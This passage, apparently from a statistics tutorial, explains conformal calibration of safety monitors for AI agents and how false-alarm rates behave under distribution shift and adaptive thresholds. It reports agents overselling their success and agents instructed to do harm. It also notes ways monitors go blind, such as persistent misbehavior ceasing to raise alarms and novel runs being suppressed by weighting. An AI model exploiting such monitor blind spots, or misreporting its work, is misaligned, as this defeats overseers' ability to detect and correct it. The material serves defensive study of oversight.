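Suppose the company checks a batch of 20 runs against its 99 benign runs with a 10% target. The table lists the five lowest p-values, and the other 15 are all above 0.10.

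| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | No |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.015 | No |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.025 | No |

The procedure flags the first four runs, although the first and third p-values exceed their own limits. This is roughly because, if all *m* runs were benign, about *m* × 0.02 = 0.4 of them would have p-values of 0.02 or less by chance. Four runs have p-values that low, so about a tenth of the flagged runs should be false alarms.

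In a batch with no misbehavior, every alarm is false, so the false discovery rate is the probability of raising any alarm. With a 10% target, the procedure flags nothing in at least 90% of such batches, on average over calibration sets.

The procedure needs the whole batch before it can flag anything, so it suits a nightly review better than a monitor that has to block a command immediately. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that versions for streams exist but are more conservative, because they cannot use later p-values.

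### Why shared calibration data matter

The rough argument above leaves out the dependence between the p-values in a batch, which all come from the same calibration set. If the 99 calibration runs have unusually low scores, every new benign run looks more suspicious than it should. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* shows that the p-values of any two benign runs have a correlation of 1/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of calibration runs. With 99 calibration runs, the correlation is about 1%.

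Even such a weak correlation can invalidate a method that adds up evidence over many cases. Fisher's combination test, for example, sums the logarithms of the p-values to decide whether a batch contains any anomalies. With a nominal false alarm rate of 5% and a batch three times as large as the calibration set, the true rate approaches 20.5% as both sets grow. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, it is about 72% or more.

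The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid despite the dependence between conformal p-values. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues prove that these p-values have a property called positive regression dependence. Roughly, learning that one benign case has a higher p-value never makes it less likely that the others are high too. Statisticians already knew that the procedure works under this condition, so the false discovery rate is at most α times the share of benign cases in the batch. The proof assumes that the benign cases are independent and that no scores tie.

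Deng and Fu extend the result to tied scores, provided that the monitor breaks ties with a separate random number for each run. The guarantee no longer holds if the monitor gives the smaller random numbers to the runs with higher scores. In a simulation with a 5% target, doing so raised the false discovery rate to between 31% and 36%.

This guarantee, too, is an average over calibration sets. Bates and colleagues tested it on public datasets with a 20% target, using a variant that also estimates the share of benign cases. On credit card fraud data, 19% of alarms were false on average, but in the worst tenth of calibration sets at least 23% were. On mammography data, the average was also 19%, but the worst tenth had at least 29%.

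They also developed stricter p-values that are valid for at least 90% of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration examples, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. This kept the share of false alarms at or very near the target for nine calibration sets in ten, but it reduced detection from 68% to 61% on credit card fraud and from 42% to 10% on handwritten digits.

Even with a good calibration set, the share of alarms that are false in a single batch can be well above the expected share. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) gives an upper bound on the actual share in the batch at hand. The method simulates the joint distribution of benign p-values, which, without ties, depends only on the numbers of calibration and test cases. This produces a curve that lies above the true share at every threshold at once, with a chosen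 probability such as 90%. An engineer can therefore pick a threshold after seeing the whole curve, whereas the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee no longer holds if the engineer changes its target after seeing the results.

### When the procedure can flag nothing

A conformal p-value can't be lower than 1/(*n* + 1). To flag *k* runs, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs a p-value of at most α*k*/*m*, so it must flag at least

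*m* / (α(*n* + 1))

runs or none at all. With 99 benign runs, a batch of 1,000 and a 10% target, the minimum is 100. If 10 of the 1,000 runs are misbehaving and the scorer is perfect, those 10 will score above all the calibration runs, and so will about 10 benign runs. That makes 20, and the procedure flags nothing. With 999 benign runs, the minimum falls to 10, and the procedure can flag all the misbehaving runs along with about one benign run.

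Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, turn this into a rule of thumb. If *k* anomalies in a batch of *m* are clear enough to detect, the calibration set should hold about *m*/(α*k*) examples, where α is the target false discovery rate. The provider with a million sessions a day, 8 detectable harmful ones and a 10% target should therefore have about 1.25 million benign examples. Mary and Roquain also prove that when the calibration set is much smaller than the batch, no method can in general both control the false discovery rate and detect nearly as much as one that knows the distribution of benign scores.

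Splitting the day into 1,000 batches of 1,000 sessions doesn't help either. A calibration set of 9,999 would then be enough to flag a single session. But at least 990 of the batches contain no harmful session, and each of these has about a 10% chance of producing a false alarm. The provider would get false alarms in about 99 of these batches every day, compared with at most 10 true alarms, even though each batch meets the 10% target.

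The requirement is much easier to meet for common misbehavior. The analysis of coding transcripts mentioned earlier found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of sessions, or 18 in a batch of 1,000. If 14 of those stood out clearly, about 700 benign examples would be enough for a 10% target.

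## How distribution shift changes the false alarm rate

Suppose the company sets its threshold in spring, using 99 benign runs and a 1% limit on false alarms, and keeps it for the rest of the year. The limit holds only if later benign runs resemble the spring ones. Statisticians call a difference between the two a distribution shift. When the limit is as low as 1%, even a small shift can multiply the number of false alarms.

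### How benign runs come to differ

A new underlying model may slightly change every run. Monitors that read activations are especially vulnerable, because an update can alter the activations even if the agent behaves the same. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained such monitors on base models and tested them after routine updates. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, had little effect on the monitors, but fine-tuning often made them unreliable. Probes for private data degraded most, while probes for whether the model refuses a request held up comparatively well. Duan recommends rechecking activation monitors after any fine-tuning.

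New tools, tasks and users can produce runs unlike any in the calibration set. If the agent gains access to the company's payment system in July, the 99 spring runs contain no examples of harmless work in that system.

The calibration set can also be unrepresentative from the first day if it holds only runs that engineers could easily confirm as benign. Election forecasting has a similar problem, because the first counties to report are not a random sample. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) simulated this problem in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* with data from the 2020 US presidential election. They used 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the change in the Democratic vote in 1,957 counties elsewhere. The standard conformal ranges were designed to miss the true value in 10% of counties but missed it in about 26%.

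A distribution shift changes the false alarm rate only if it changes the monitor's scores. If employees start asking for programs in a different programming language and the monitor scores those runs as before, the false alarm rate stays the same. A shift can also lower the rate. CURA looks for English phrases such as "not working", so an agent that reasoned in Spanish would tend to score lower, and the monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more failures. Barber and colleagues note that without further assumptions, nobody can tell in advance whether a shift will raise or lower the error rate.

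### Two bounds

The total variation distance *d* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. One such event is that a benign run scores above the threshold. For any fixed threshold, this event is therefore at most *d* more likely among new benign runs than among old ones. If the average false alarm rate was at most α before the shift, it is now at most

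α + *d*

This bound assumes that the new run is independent of the calibration set. The worst case can occur. For example, if 5% of benign runs use a new tool and the monitor raises an alarm on all of them, a false alarm rate of 1% rises to almost 6%.

The bound is nearly useless for low false alarm rates. With α = 1% and *d* = 5%, it allows a rate of 6%, six times the intended rate. A stricter threshold barely helps, since α = 0.1% still allows 5.1%. To guarantee a rate below 2% with α = 1%, the company would have to know that *d* is below 1%, which is very hard to establish. Even if it scored 1,000 benign runs from before the shift and 1,000 from after, its estimate of the change in a common event's frequency would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

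The second bound limits how much more common any kind of benign run can become. Divide benign runs into kinds as finely as necessary. The false alarm rate is the sum, over all kinds, of each kind's share of runs multiplied by its own false alarm rate. If no share grows by more than a factor of *B*, and the runs within each kind stay the same, the sum can't grow by more than a factor of *B* either. The new rate is at most

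*B* × α

With α = 1% and *B* = 2, the bound is 2%. The table compares the bounds for three changes, assuming the shares of all other kinds of run shrink in proportion.

| Change in benign runs | *d* | *B* | α + *d* | *B* × α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks rise from 30% to 60% of runs | 30% | 2 | 31% | 2% |
| Database migrations rise from 1% to 3% of runs | 2% | 3 | 3% | 3% |
| A new tool appears in 5% of runs | 5% | No limit | 6% | None |

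The second bound is much better when the mix of familiar runs changes a lot. It fails when an entirely new kind of run appears, because the share of such runs has grown from zero, and so by an infinite factor.

For the same reason, it helps to confirm at least a few hard cases. Suppose 60% of the company's benign runs are easy to confirm as benign and 40% are hard. If engineers calibrate only on easy runs, *B* is unbounded, and the first bound limits the false alarm rate to 41%. If they confirm 90% of the easy runs they look at and 30% of the hard ones, hard runs make up 18% of the calibration set. The hard runs' 40% share of actual benign traffic is 2.2 times as large, so the false alarm rate is at most 2.2%. This assumes that the hard runs they confirm have scores similar to those they can't confirm.

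### When every score moves

A model update may change the scores of all runs rather than the mix of runs. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) shows that a curve can describe a shift in new cases by mapping each threshold's old error rate to its new one.

For example, suppose a benign run scores above *t* with probability e^(−*t*), and an update makes every score 50% higher. A false alarm rate of *x* then becomes *x*^(2/3), so 10% becomes 22%, 1% becomes 4.6%, and 0.1% becomes 1%. Lower rates grow by larger factors, so no finite *B* covers every threshold. The distance *d* is 15%, so for a threshold whose old rate was 1%, the first bound gives 16%, more than three times the true rate of 4.6%.

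The same curve applies to a high-confidence guarantee. If the company was 95% confident that the rate was at most 1%, it can now be 95% confident only that the rate is at most 4.6%. Collecting more calibration runs from before the update would not help.

### Calibration runs that each differ by their own amount

Calibration runs often span several months, so older ones may resemble today's runs less than recent ones do. The bound that Barber and colleagues proved covers this case. Line up the *n* calibration scores and the new score, and let *D*ᵢ be the total variation distance between this sequence and the same sequence with the new score and the *i*-th score swapped. The false alarm rate is at most

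α + (*D*₁ + *D*₂ + … + *D*ₙ) / (*n* + 1)

If the scores are exchangeable, every *D*ᵢ is zero and the ordinary guarantee returns. The scores don't have to be independent.

The proof extends the one for the basic rank rule, where the monitor raises an alarm exactly when the new score is extreme. A score is extreme if at most *k* of the *n* + 1 scores, including itself, are at least as high. Swapping the new score with the *i*-th score changes the probability of any event by at most *D*ᵢ, so the new score is at most *D*ᵢ more likely to be extreme than the *i*-th score is. At most *k* scores can be extreme at once, so the average probability of being extreme across all *n* + 1 scores is at most *k*/(*n* + 1). The new score's probability exceeds this average by at most the sum of the *D*ᵢ divided by *n* + 1.

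If the scores are independent, *D*ᵢ is at most 2*d*ᵢ, where *d*ᵢ is the distance between the distributions of the *i*-th score and the new one. The factor is 2 because a swap puts two scores in the wrong place. Suppose the company collected one benign run a day for 99 days, and each day of age adds 0.1 percentage points to *d*ᵢ. The distances add up to 4.95, so the bound is α plus 9.9 percentage points (2 × 4.95/100). With a 1% target, the false alarm rate is only guaranteed to be at most 10.9%, even though the distance between the oldest score's distribution and today's is less than 10 percentage points.

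This bound, too, adds a fixed amount that can swamp a low target. Barber and colleagues acknowledge this and give a second one for independent examples. If each calibration example comes from today's distribution with probability 1 − ε and from anywhere else with probability ε, the false alarm rate is at most

α / (1 − ε)

This is the *B* × α bound again, with *B* = 1/(1 − ε). For example, suppose 10 of the 99 runs predate a change that completely altered the scores. The additive bound rises from 1% to 11%, but the second bound rises only to 1.1%. The second figure is realistic because, at worst, the ten old runs score so low that they have no effect. The threshold is then the highest of the other 89 scores, which a run from today exceeds with probability 1/90. A few outdated runs in the calibration set therefore raise the false alarm rate only slightly, while a new kind of run that is missing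 from the set can raise it much more.

Barber and colleagues also measured the effect of gradual change, using two and a half years of Australian electricity data. With a 10% target, the standard method's error rate was 14.8% on the data in its original order and 10.1% after they randomly shuffled it.

### Three monitors that exceeded their targets

In the AgentDojo test of activation monitors, Gao calibrated thresholds to limit the false alarm rate to 10% with 95% confidence. On the test cases, the rate was 18.7% for the activation monitor and 20% for both the text monitor and the monitor that combined text and activations. The test cases involved different user tasks from the calibration cases, but the agent, attack and monitors were the same. At the stricter 5% limit, all three monitors met the target, with rates between 0% and 2.7%.

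Kumar and colleagues applied CURA, without recalibrating it, to runs in which Claude Opus 5 had replaced qwen3.7-plus as the agent's planner. The false alarm rate tripled. The monitor could still distinguish failures from successes to some extent, but its AUROC fell from about 0.83 on the original runs to 0.717. The runs with the new planner appear to have been second attempts at tasks the original agent had failed, so harder tasks may explain part of the increase in false alarms. Kumar and colleagues conclude that each new setup needs its own threshold.

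Bista and colleagues calibrated their email classifiers on legitimate messages from one public collection and tested them on another. BERT, calibrated on Enron emails with a 1% limit on false alarms, raised them on 2.1% of 801 SpamAssassin emails. The rate was 1.1% when both sets came from SpamAssassin, a difference of only about eight emails. GPT-4o, calibrated on SpamAssassin, had a false alarm rate of 1.7% on 3,110 Enron emails, compared with 0.1% when both sets came from Enron. Its coarse scores probably made the increase larger. Claude's rate stayed below 1% whether it was calibrated on Enron and tested on SpamAssassin or the reverse.

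These results also show why the distance between scores matters more than the distance between inputs. A simple text classifier could almost always identify which collection an email came from, so the distance between the collections is probably close to its maximum of 1. The α + *d* bound would allow a false alarm rate of nearly 100% if *d* were measured on the emails instead of their scores.

### Bad luck or shift?

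The observed false alarm rate can exceed its target even when the benign cases have not changed, because of chance in which cases end up in the calibration set or the test set. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) gives the exact distribution of the number of false alarms, accounting for both sources of chance. This distribution is beta-binomial, because the false alarm rate follows a beta distribution across calibration sets and the number of false alarms at a given rate is binomial.

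In Gao's test, the activation monitor's threshold was the fifth largest of 100 benign calibration scores. It raised alarms on 14 of 75 benign test cases, when the expected number was 75 × 5/101, or 3.7. The probability of 14 or more can be found by counting:

1. Combine the 100 calibration scores and the 75 test scores and sort them from highest to lowest.
2. Look at the 18 highest. If 14 or more test scores lie above the fifth largest calibration score, at most four of these 18 come from the calibration set. The reverse is also true.
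3. If nothing has changed, any 18 of the 175 scores are equally likely to be the highest. On average, 18 × 100/175, or about 10, would come from the calibration set.
4. The probability that at most four do is 0.17%.

The same method works for any threshold. If the threshold is the *r*-th largest of *n* calibration scores and *j* of *m* new benign cases raise alarms, the engineers look at the *j* + *r* − 1 highest scores. They then calculate the probability that at most *r* − 1 of them come from the calibration set. A spreadsheet can do this with its hypergeometric function. Without ties, the probability of exactly *j* alarms is

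C(*j* + *r* − 1, *j*) × C(*m* − *j* + *n* − *r*, *m* − *j*) / C(*n* + *m*, *m*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Ties can only make the check more cautious.

A simpler binomial test, which assumes that the threshold's false alarm rate is exactly 5/101, would be misleading here because it ignores the chance that the threshold itself was unlucky. It would put the probability of 14 or more alarms at about 1 in 60,000, which is a hundred times too small. Eight alarms would have put the observed rate at 10.7%, above the 10% limit, but luck alone produces eight or more with probability 8%.

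Gao concludes that the calibration and test cases come from different distributions. That is likely, but the 0.17% probably overstates the evidence. AgentDojo combines each user task with several attacks, and Gao kept all cases that share a user task on the same side of the split. If those cases get similar scores, the 75 test cases contain less information than 75 independent ones, and chance in the choice of tasks could explain more of the excess.

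The check can also reveal a programming error. The tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* recommends randomly splitting the same data many times and comparing the observed error rates with their theoretical distribution. Random splits rule out a shift, so a clear mismatch probably means the code is wrong. Engineers should run this test before they blame a change in traffic.

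A small sample will miss many real shifts. Suppose the company's threshold is the fifth largest of 99 scores, and engineers read 100 new benign runs. Without a shift, they would expect five false alarms, and the probability of seeing at least 12 would be below 5%, so they could take 12 as evidence of a shift. But if the false alarm rate had doubled to 10%, they would usually see fewer than 12. The engineers also have to choose the new runs at random and read those that raised no alarm, since they need to know how many of the runs are benign.

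### When one group gets most of the false alarms

Because the limit applies only to the average over all benign runs, a group with a share *w* of those runs can have a false alarm rate as high as α/*w*. If one team accounts for 5% of the company's benign runs, its rate can reach 20% under a 1% limit, provided nobody else gets any false alarms.

Real monitors' false alarm rates seem to vary with the type of task. The AgentDojo text monitor had a 14% false alarm rate on Slack tasks, but this comes from only two of 14 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 43%. Kumar and colleagues report that CURA's false alarm rate at the 10% limit was 6.6% overall, 10.8% on tasks that involve several applications, and zero on image editing and operating system tasks. The tasks with several applications produced only seven false alarms, so chance could explain the difference.

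When the false alarm rate differs between kinds of run, the overall rate depends on the mix of runs. Suppose the monitor raises false alarms on 16% of benign migrations and 0.2% of other benign runs. If migrations make up 5% of benign runs, the overall rate is just under 1%. If they grow to 20%, it rises to 3.4%, even though the rate for each kind of run is unchanged. The *B* × α bound is 4% here because the share of migrations has quadrupled.

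One team's false alarm rate can also change while the overall rate stays the same. A model update might raise the scores of migrations and lower those of routine edits, so that the migration team's rate doubles while the overall rate stays at 1%. A beta-binomial check on all runs together would miss this, so the company would have to count false alarms separately for each team. Guaranteeing a 5% limit at 95% confidence takes at least 59 labeled benign runs, so separate guarantees for 20 teams would take at least 1,180. Gao reports group rates without certifying them, because several of AgentDojo's simulated workspaces had too few cases.

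## Adjusting for distribution shift

In autumn, the company starts moving its databases to a new provider. Database migrations used to make up 10% of its agent's benign runs and now make up 70%. The engineers set their threshold for a 5% false alarm rate using 100 benign runs from before the change, 10 of them migrations. If benign migrations tend to score high, the false alarm rate is now well above 5%.

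The engineers can always collect new runs and set a new threshold. They can correct the old threshold instead if they know enough about how the distribution has changed.

### A separate threshold for each group

If only the mix of runs has changed, the engineers can apply the rank rule separately to migrations and to all other runs. As long as new benign migrations are exchangeable with the old ones, at most 5% of them raise a false alarm on average, and the same holds for the other runs. The overall rate is then at most 5% for any mix. This method, called Mondrian conformal prediction, also prevents one group from having a high false alarm rate while the overall rate stays below 5%.

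The drawback is that each group needs its own calibration set. Ten migrations are too few for a 5% level, so the monitor can't raise an alarm on any migration until the engineers have read nine more. The table shows the minimum for a company with 20 groups.

| Guarantee for a 5% limit | Benign runs per group | Total for 20 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 19 | 380 |
| 95% confidence for each group separately | 59 | 1,180 |
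| 95% confidence for all 20 groups at once | 117 | 2,340 |

Engineers can sample extra calibration runs from rare groups, provided they sample at random within each group and define the groups before seeing the calibration scores. Separate thresholds for each group don't help with a kind of run that is missing from the calibration set, or with a model update that changes the scores within every group.

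### Weighting the calibration runs

Many shifts don't divide neatly into groups. For example, tasks may gradually get longer and involve more files. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) handles such shifts by giving each run a weight, which is how common that kind of run is now divided by how common it was at calibration. Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio. In the company's case, migrations get a weight of 70%/10%, or 7, and all other runs get 30%/90%, or 1/3.

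The conformal p-value then adds up weights instead of counting runs:

*p* = (*w* + total weight of the calibration runs that score at least as high) / (*w* + total weight of all calibration runs)

Here *w* is the weight of the new run. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary formula.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose someone shuffles the new benign run in with the 100 old ones. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of a run *x* under the old distribution, so that its probability under the new distribution is *w*(*x*)*f*(*x*). If run *i* is the new one, the probability of the whole collection is the product of all 101 values of *f*, multiplied by *w*ᵢ, the weight of run *i*. The product of the *f* values is the same for every *i*, so run *i* is the new one with probability *w*ᵢ divided by the sum of all 101 weights.

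The rest of the proof is the same as for the ordinary rule. A run is extreme if the runs scoring at least as high, including itself, have at most a fraction α of the total weight. Together, the extreme runs then have at most a fraction α of the weight, so the new run is extreme, and therefore raises a false alarm, with probability at most α.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise, using prediction ranges that should miss 10% of the values. They created a shift by resampling the test data. The unweighted ranges missed 17.8% of the values, and the weighted ones missed 9.2%.

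### How many examples the weights leave

Weighting makes the threshold depend mostly on the few runs with high weights. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

(*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)² / (*w*₁² + *w*₂² + … + *w*ₙ²)

The company's weights add up to 10 × 7 + 90 × 1/3 = 100, and their squares add up to 10 × 49 + 90 × 1/9 = 500. The effective sample size of the 100 runs is therefore only 100²/500 = 20. In the airfoil tests, results from weighted calibration varied about as much as results from ordinary calibration on a sample of the effective size.

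The effective sample size can still overstate how well a monitor can detect misbehavior. Twenty ordinary examples would allow alarms at a 5% level, but a new migration has a weight of 7, so its p-value can't be lower than 7/107, or 6.5%. The monitor therefore never raises an alarm on a migration and misses all misbehavior in migrations. For the same reason, a run unlike anything in the calibration set gets a very large weight and a p-value close to 1. Weighting protects the false alarm rate by preventing alarms on the least familiar runs, which may be the ones the company most wants to check.

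Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, measured how weighting affects detection on public datasets, with a 10% limit on the share of alarms that are false. On a medical dataset with 178 training examples, weighting cut the detection rate from 28% to zero. With random tie-breaking, weighting cut it from 44% to 9%. They split the data at random, so there was little or no shift for the weights to correct. On a satellite dataset with about 2,200 training examples, the detection rate barely changed.

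A high-confidence guarantee also takes more data under distribution shift. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) derives such a guarantee for weighted thresholds. With a 5% limit on the false alarm rate, 95% confidence and no weight above 4, one version needs about 1,100 examples before it can certify any threshold, compared with 59 for the ordinary rule without a shift.

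### Errors in the weights

The company knows the weights only if it knows how the mix of runs has changed. If it doesn't, the engineers can estimate them by training a classifier to distinguish old runs from new ones. If the classifier gives a run a probability *q* of being new, the run's weight is proportional to *q*/(1 − *q*). With weights estimated this way, Tibshirani and colleagues' ranges missed 9.0% of the values, which was as good as the result with the true weights. But they tested the method on airfoil measurements with only five features each, and an agent's transcript is far more complicated.

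The classifier needs many new runs, though nobody has to label them. The weights should describe only benign runs, but unlabeled runs also include misbehavior. If the agent starts misbehaving in a new way, the classifier will give those runs high weights, which raises their p-values and can prevent an alarm.

Errors in the weights raise the limit on the false alarm rate by at most half their average absolute size. Pournaderi credits this bound to Lei and Candès and proves a counterpart for high-confidence guarantees. If the engineers believe that migrations make up 60% of benign runs when the true share is 70%, the limit rises from 5% to 15%. The actual excess is a tenth of the difference between the false alarm rates for migrations and for other runs. Pournaderi notes that errors in the weights raise the false alarm rate only if they are related to the score.

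Hennhöfer and colleagues add that the guarantee covers one test at a time. Weighted p-values can depend on each other in ways that invalidate the usual proof for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Jin and Candès provide a replacement in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (2023).

### Favoring recent or similar runs

If benign runs drift slowly, the engineers can give recent runs more weight without estimating any likelihood ratios. Barber and colleagues' bound for calibration runs that each differ by their own amount extends to this case. With weights between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, the false alarm rate is at most

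α + (*w*₁*D*₁ + *w*₂*D*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*D*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ + 1)

where *D*ᵢ again measures how much swapping the *i*-th score with the new one changes the distribution of the whole sequence.

In the previous section's example, there was one benign run a day for 99 days, and each day of age added at most 0.2 percentage points to *D*ᵢ. The table shows what happens if the weights shrink with age.

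| Weight of a run from *d* days ago | Total weight | Lowest possible p-value | Amount added to α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1.0% | 9.9 points |
| 0.97^*d* | 30.7 | 3.1% | 5.5 points |
| 0.9^*d* | 9.0 | 10.0% | 1.8 points |

Faster decay limits how much drift can affect the false alarm rate, but it also uses less data. With a weight of 0.9^*d*, the monitor can't raise an alarm at a 5% level.

*Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that learns how to weight past forecast errors. A pretrained model forecasts a signal, such as a sensor reading, and the size of its error is the score. The detector regularly adjusts the weights to make recent p-values as close to uniform as possible, while keeping the total weight high enough to allow p-values as low as 1%. In a periodic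 signal, it learned to give more weight to errors from similar points in the cycle.

The detector had an average false alarm rate of 7.7% on seven groups of datasets with the forecasting model Chronos, compared with 11.1% for a fixed conformal calibration. Its calibration error, which measures the gap between nominal and actual false alarm rates, was 0.025, against 0.038 for the fixed calibration. These results are encouraging, but Martinez Gil and colleagues picked each method's best threshold in hindsight, so the results don't show whether the detector would stay within a false alarm limit set in advance. The false alarm rates also varied more between datasets than between the two methods. Since the detector learns its weights from the scores, the bound for fixed weights doesn't strictly apply.

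The detector also adapts to anomalies that last. Martinez Gil and colleagues consider this an advantage because it leads to fewer alarms. In a monitor of AI agents, however, persistent misbehavior could soon stop raising alarms.

### Preparing for the worst plausible shift

Before a change, the company has no new runs from which to estimate weights. It can instead choose a limit on the size of the shift and set a threshold strict enough for every shift within that limit. Cauchois and colleagues developed this approach in *Robust Validation*. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) explains that, given a limit on the divergence between the old and new distributions, there is a stricter level at which the error rate stays within its target.

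The company needs a stricter or looser level depending on how it measures the shift. In an example from Pournaderi, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of cases at calibration and about 1% later. The table shows the calibration level the engineers would need to keep the average false alarm rate at or below 5% after any shift of that size.

| What the company limits | Limit | Calibration level | Minimum benign runs |
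|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 1% | 4.0% | 24 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.2 | 0.86% | 115 |
| Largest weight | 21 | 0.24% | 419 |

The first and last rows use the α + *d* and *B* × α bounds from the previous section. The chi-squared divergence is the average squared weight of the old runs, minus 1. If it is at most ρ, an old false alarm rate of *a* can grow to at most *a* + √(ρ*a*(1 − *a*)). The level of 0.86% makes this bound equal to 5%.

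The guarantee requires no data from after the shift, but it holds only if the shift is no larger than the company assumed. A stricter level also lowers the monitor's detection rate, even if the shift never happens.

### Adjusting the level after every run

Gibbs and Candès avoid guessing the size of the shift by correcting the level as errors come in. They call their method adaptive conformal inference and developed it for prediction, but it also works for a monitor if the errors are false alarms. The monitor raises an alarm if a run's p-value is at most αₜ. After each benign run, it updates this level:

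αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target, errₜ is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a target of 5% and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, a false alarm lowers the level by 0.475 percentage points. A benign run without an alarm raises it by 0.025 points, so 19 such runs offset one false alarm.

The long-run guarantee holds for any sequence of runs, with no assumption about where they come from. The level can never fall below −γ, because the monitor raises no alarms while the level is negative, so the next update must raise it. Adding up the first *T* updates gives

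α_(T+1) = α₁ + γ(α*T* − number of false alarms)

Since the left side is at least −γ, the number of false alarms is at most

α*T* + (α₁ + γ)/γ

If the level starts at 5%, the last term is 11, so the company has at most 61 false alarms in 1,000 benign runs, or 6.1%. Gibbs and Candès state a two-sided bound, which also limits how far the rate can fall below the target. That bound allows the rate to differ from the target by 19 percentage points after 1,000 runs, so the one-sided version is far more useful here.

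Suppose a model update raises all the scores so that a false alarm rate of *x* becomes *x*^(2/3), as in the previous section's example. The level would have to fall from 5% to 1.1% to restore the 5% rate. The table shows approximately how the level would change on average, assuming a large calibration set.

| Benign runs since the update | Level | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 13.6% |
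| 50 | 3.3% | 10.3% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 8.0% |
| 200 | 1.4% | 5.8% |

Over the 200 runs, the company would get about 17 false alarms, compared with 27 if it had kept the level fixed. A step size of 0.0005 would make the recovery ten times slower. A step size of 0.05 would let a single false alarm cut the level from 5% to 0.25%. Gibbs and Candès show that the best step size depends on how fast the distribution is changing, which an operator rarely knows. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) lists several later methods that address this problem. One comes from *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), whose experiments often compare new scores with only the most recent ones.

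### Finding out which alarms were false

The update requires someone to determine whether each alarm was false. If the company treated all alarms as false, ten correct alarms in a row would lower the level from 5% to 0.25%, making the monitor less sensitive while the agent was repeatedly misbehaving.

Reviewers don't have to read the runs that the monitor didn't flag. If the company counts them all as benign, the bound still holds, but *T* includes the misbehaving runs that the monitor missed. This makes almost no difference when misbehavior is rare.

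*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) shows how partial feedback can make adaptive thresholds fail. Language models extracted data, answered questions or classified text, and the system withheld answers that seemed unreliable to limit errors among those it gave. In 16 tests, Kotte set the threshold on one dataset and used it on another. A fixed threshold missed the target in 14 of them, and so did adaptive updates with each of seven step sizes. The updates counted every withheld answer as free of errors, so the average error rate over all inputs could meet the target while the rate among the answers users saw did not. Adaptation helped when the data changed gradually, cutting violations of the target from 60% to 4%.

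### How a good average can hide a bad week

The bound limits the total number of false alarms but allows them to cluster. Suppose the agent spends a holiday period on 2,000 routine jobs, all with p-values above 0.6. None of them raises an alarm, so the level climbs from 5% to 55%. When employees return, each ordinary run at first has a 55% chance of raising a false alarm. Over the next 500 runs, the company can expect about 117 false alarms, a rate of 23%, even though the average over all 2,500 runs is 4.7%, which is within the target.

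A simple precaution is to cap the level, say at 10%. The upper bound on false alarms still holds, because a cap can only lower the level. With the cap, any stretch of runs also has at most 21 false alarms beyond the usual 5%, so the 500 runs after the holiday could have at most 46.

Gibbs and Candès tested their method on predictions of stock market volatility, with a 10% target. The error rate stayed close to the target even during the 2008 financial crisis, while a fixed level failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae. But they averaged errors over 500 trading days, about two years, so a week with many errors would barely change the average.

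### Calibrated oversight of agents

Conformal decision theory, which Lekeufack and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the same kind of update to decisions. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use it to limit how often an AI agent takes harmful actions, rather than how often a monitor raises false alarms. The agent proposes several actions, and weaker models score them. The system picks the action with the highest value of

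usefulness − λ × concern

where concern measures how much the weaker models' scores differ from those they give a cautious default action. After each action, λ changes by η(loss − α), with a step size of η and a loss of 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if not. A harmful action therefore makes the system more cautious. The long-run rate of harm is at most α for any sequence of situations, provided that the default action is harmless and the system always chooses it when λ is high enough.

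Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 software tasks with an agent that was sometimes instructed to do harm. The share of chosen solutions that were harmful was 5.0% with a 5% target, 17.0% with a 20% target, and 55% without oversight. The 5% target roughly halved the share of tasks the system solved, from 29.0% without oversight to 14.3%. The system solved 12.0% when it always took the default action.

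The researchers knew which solutions were harmful, so the system got accurate feedback after every task. Overman and Bayati prove that a limited delay in the feedback adds only a temporary error, but they acknowledge that reliable feedback may be rare in real use. The system also becomes more cautious only after it detects harm, so it can't prevent the first disaster. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that a method based on long-run rates is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

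### Testing whether the false alarm rate has risen

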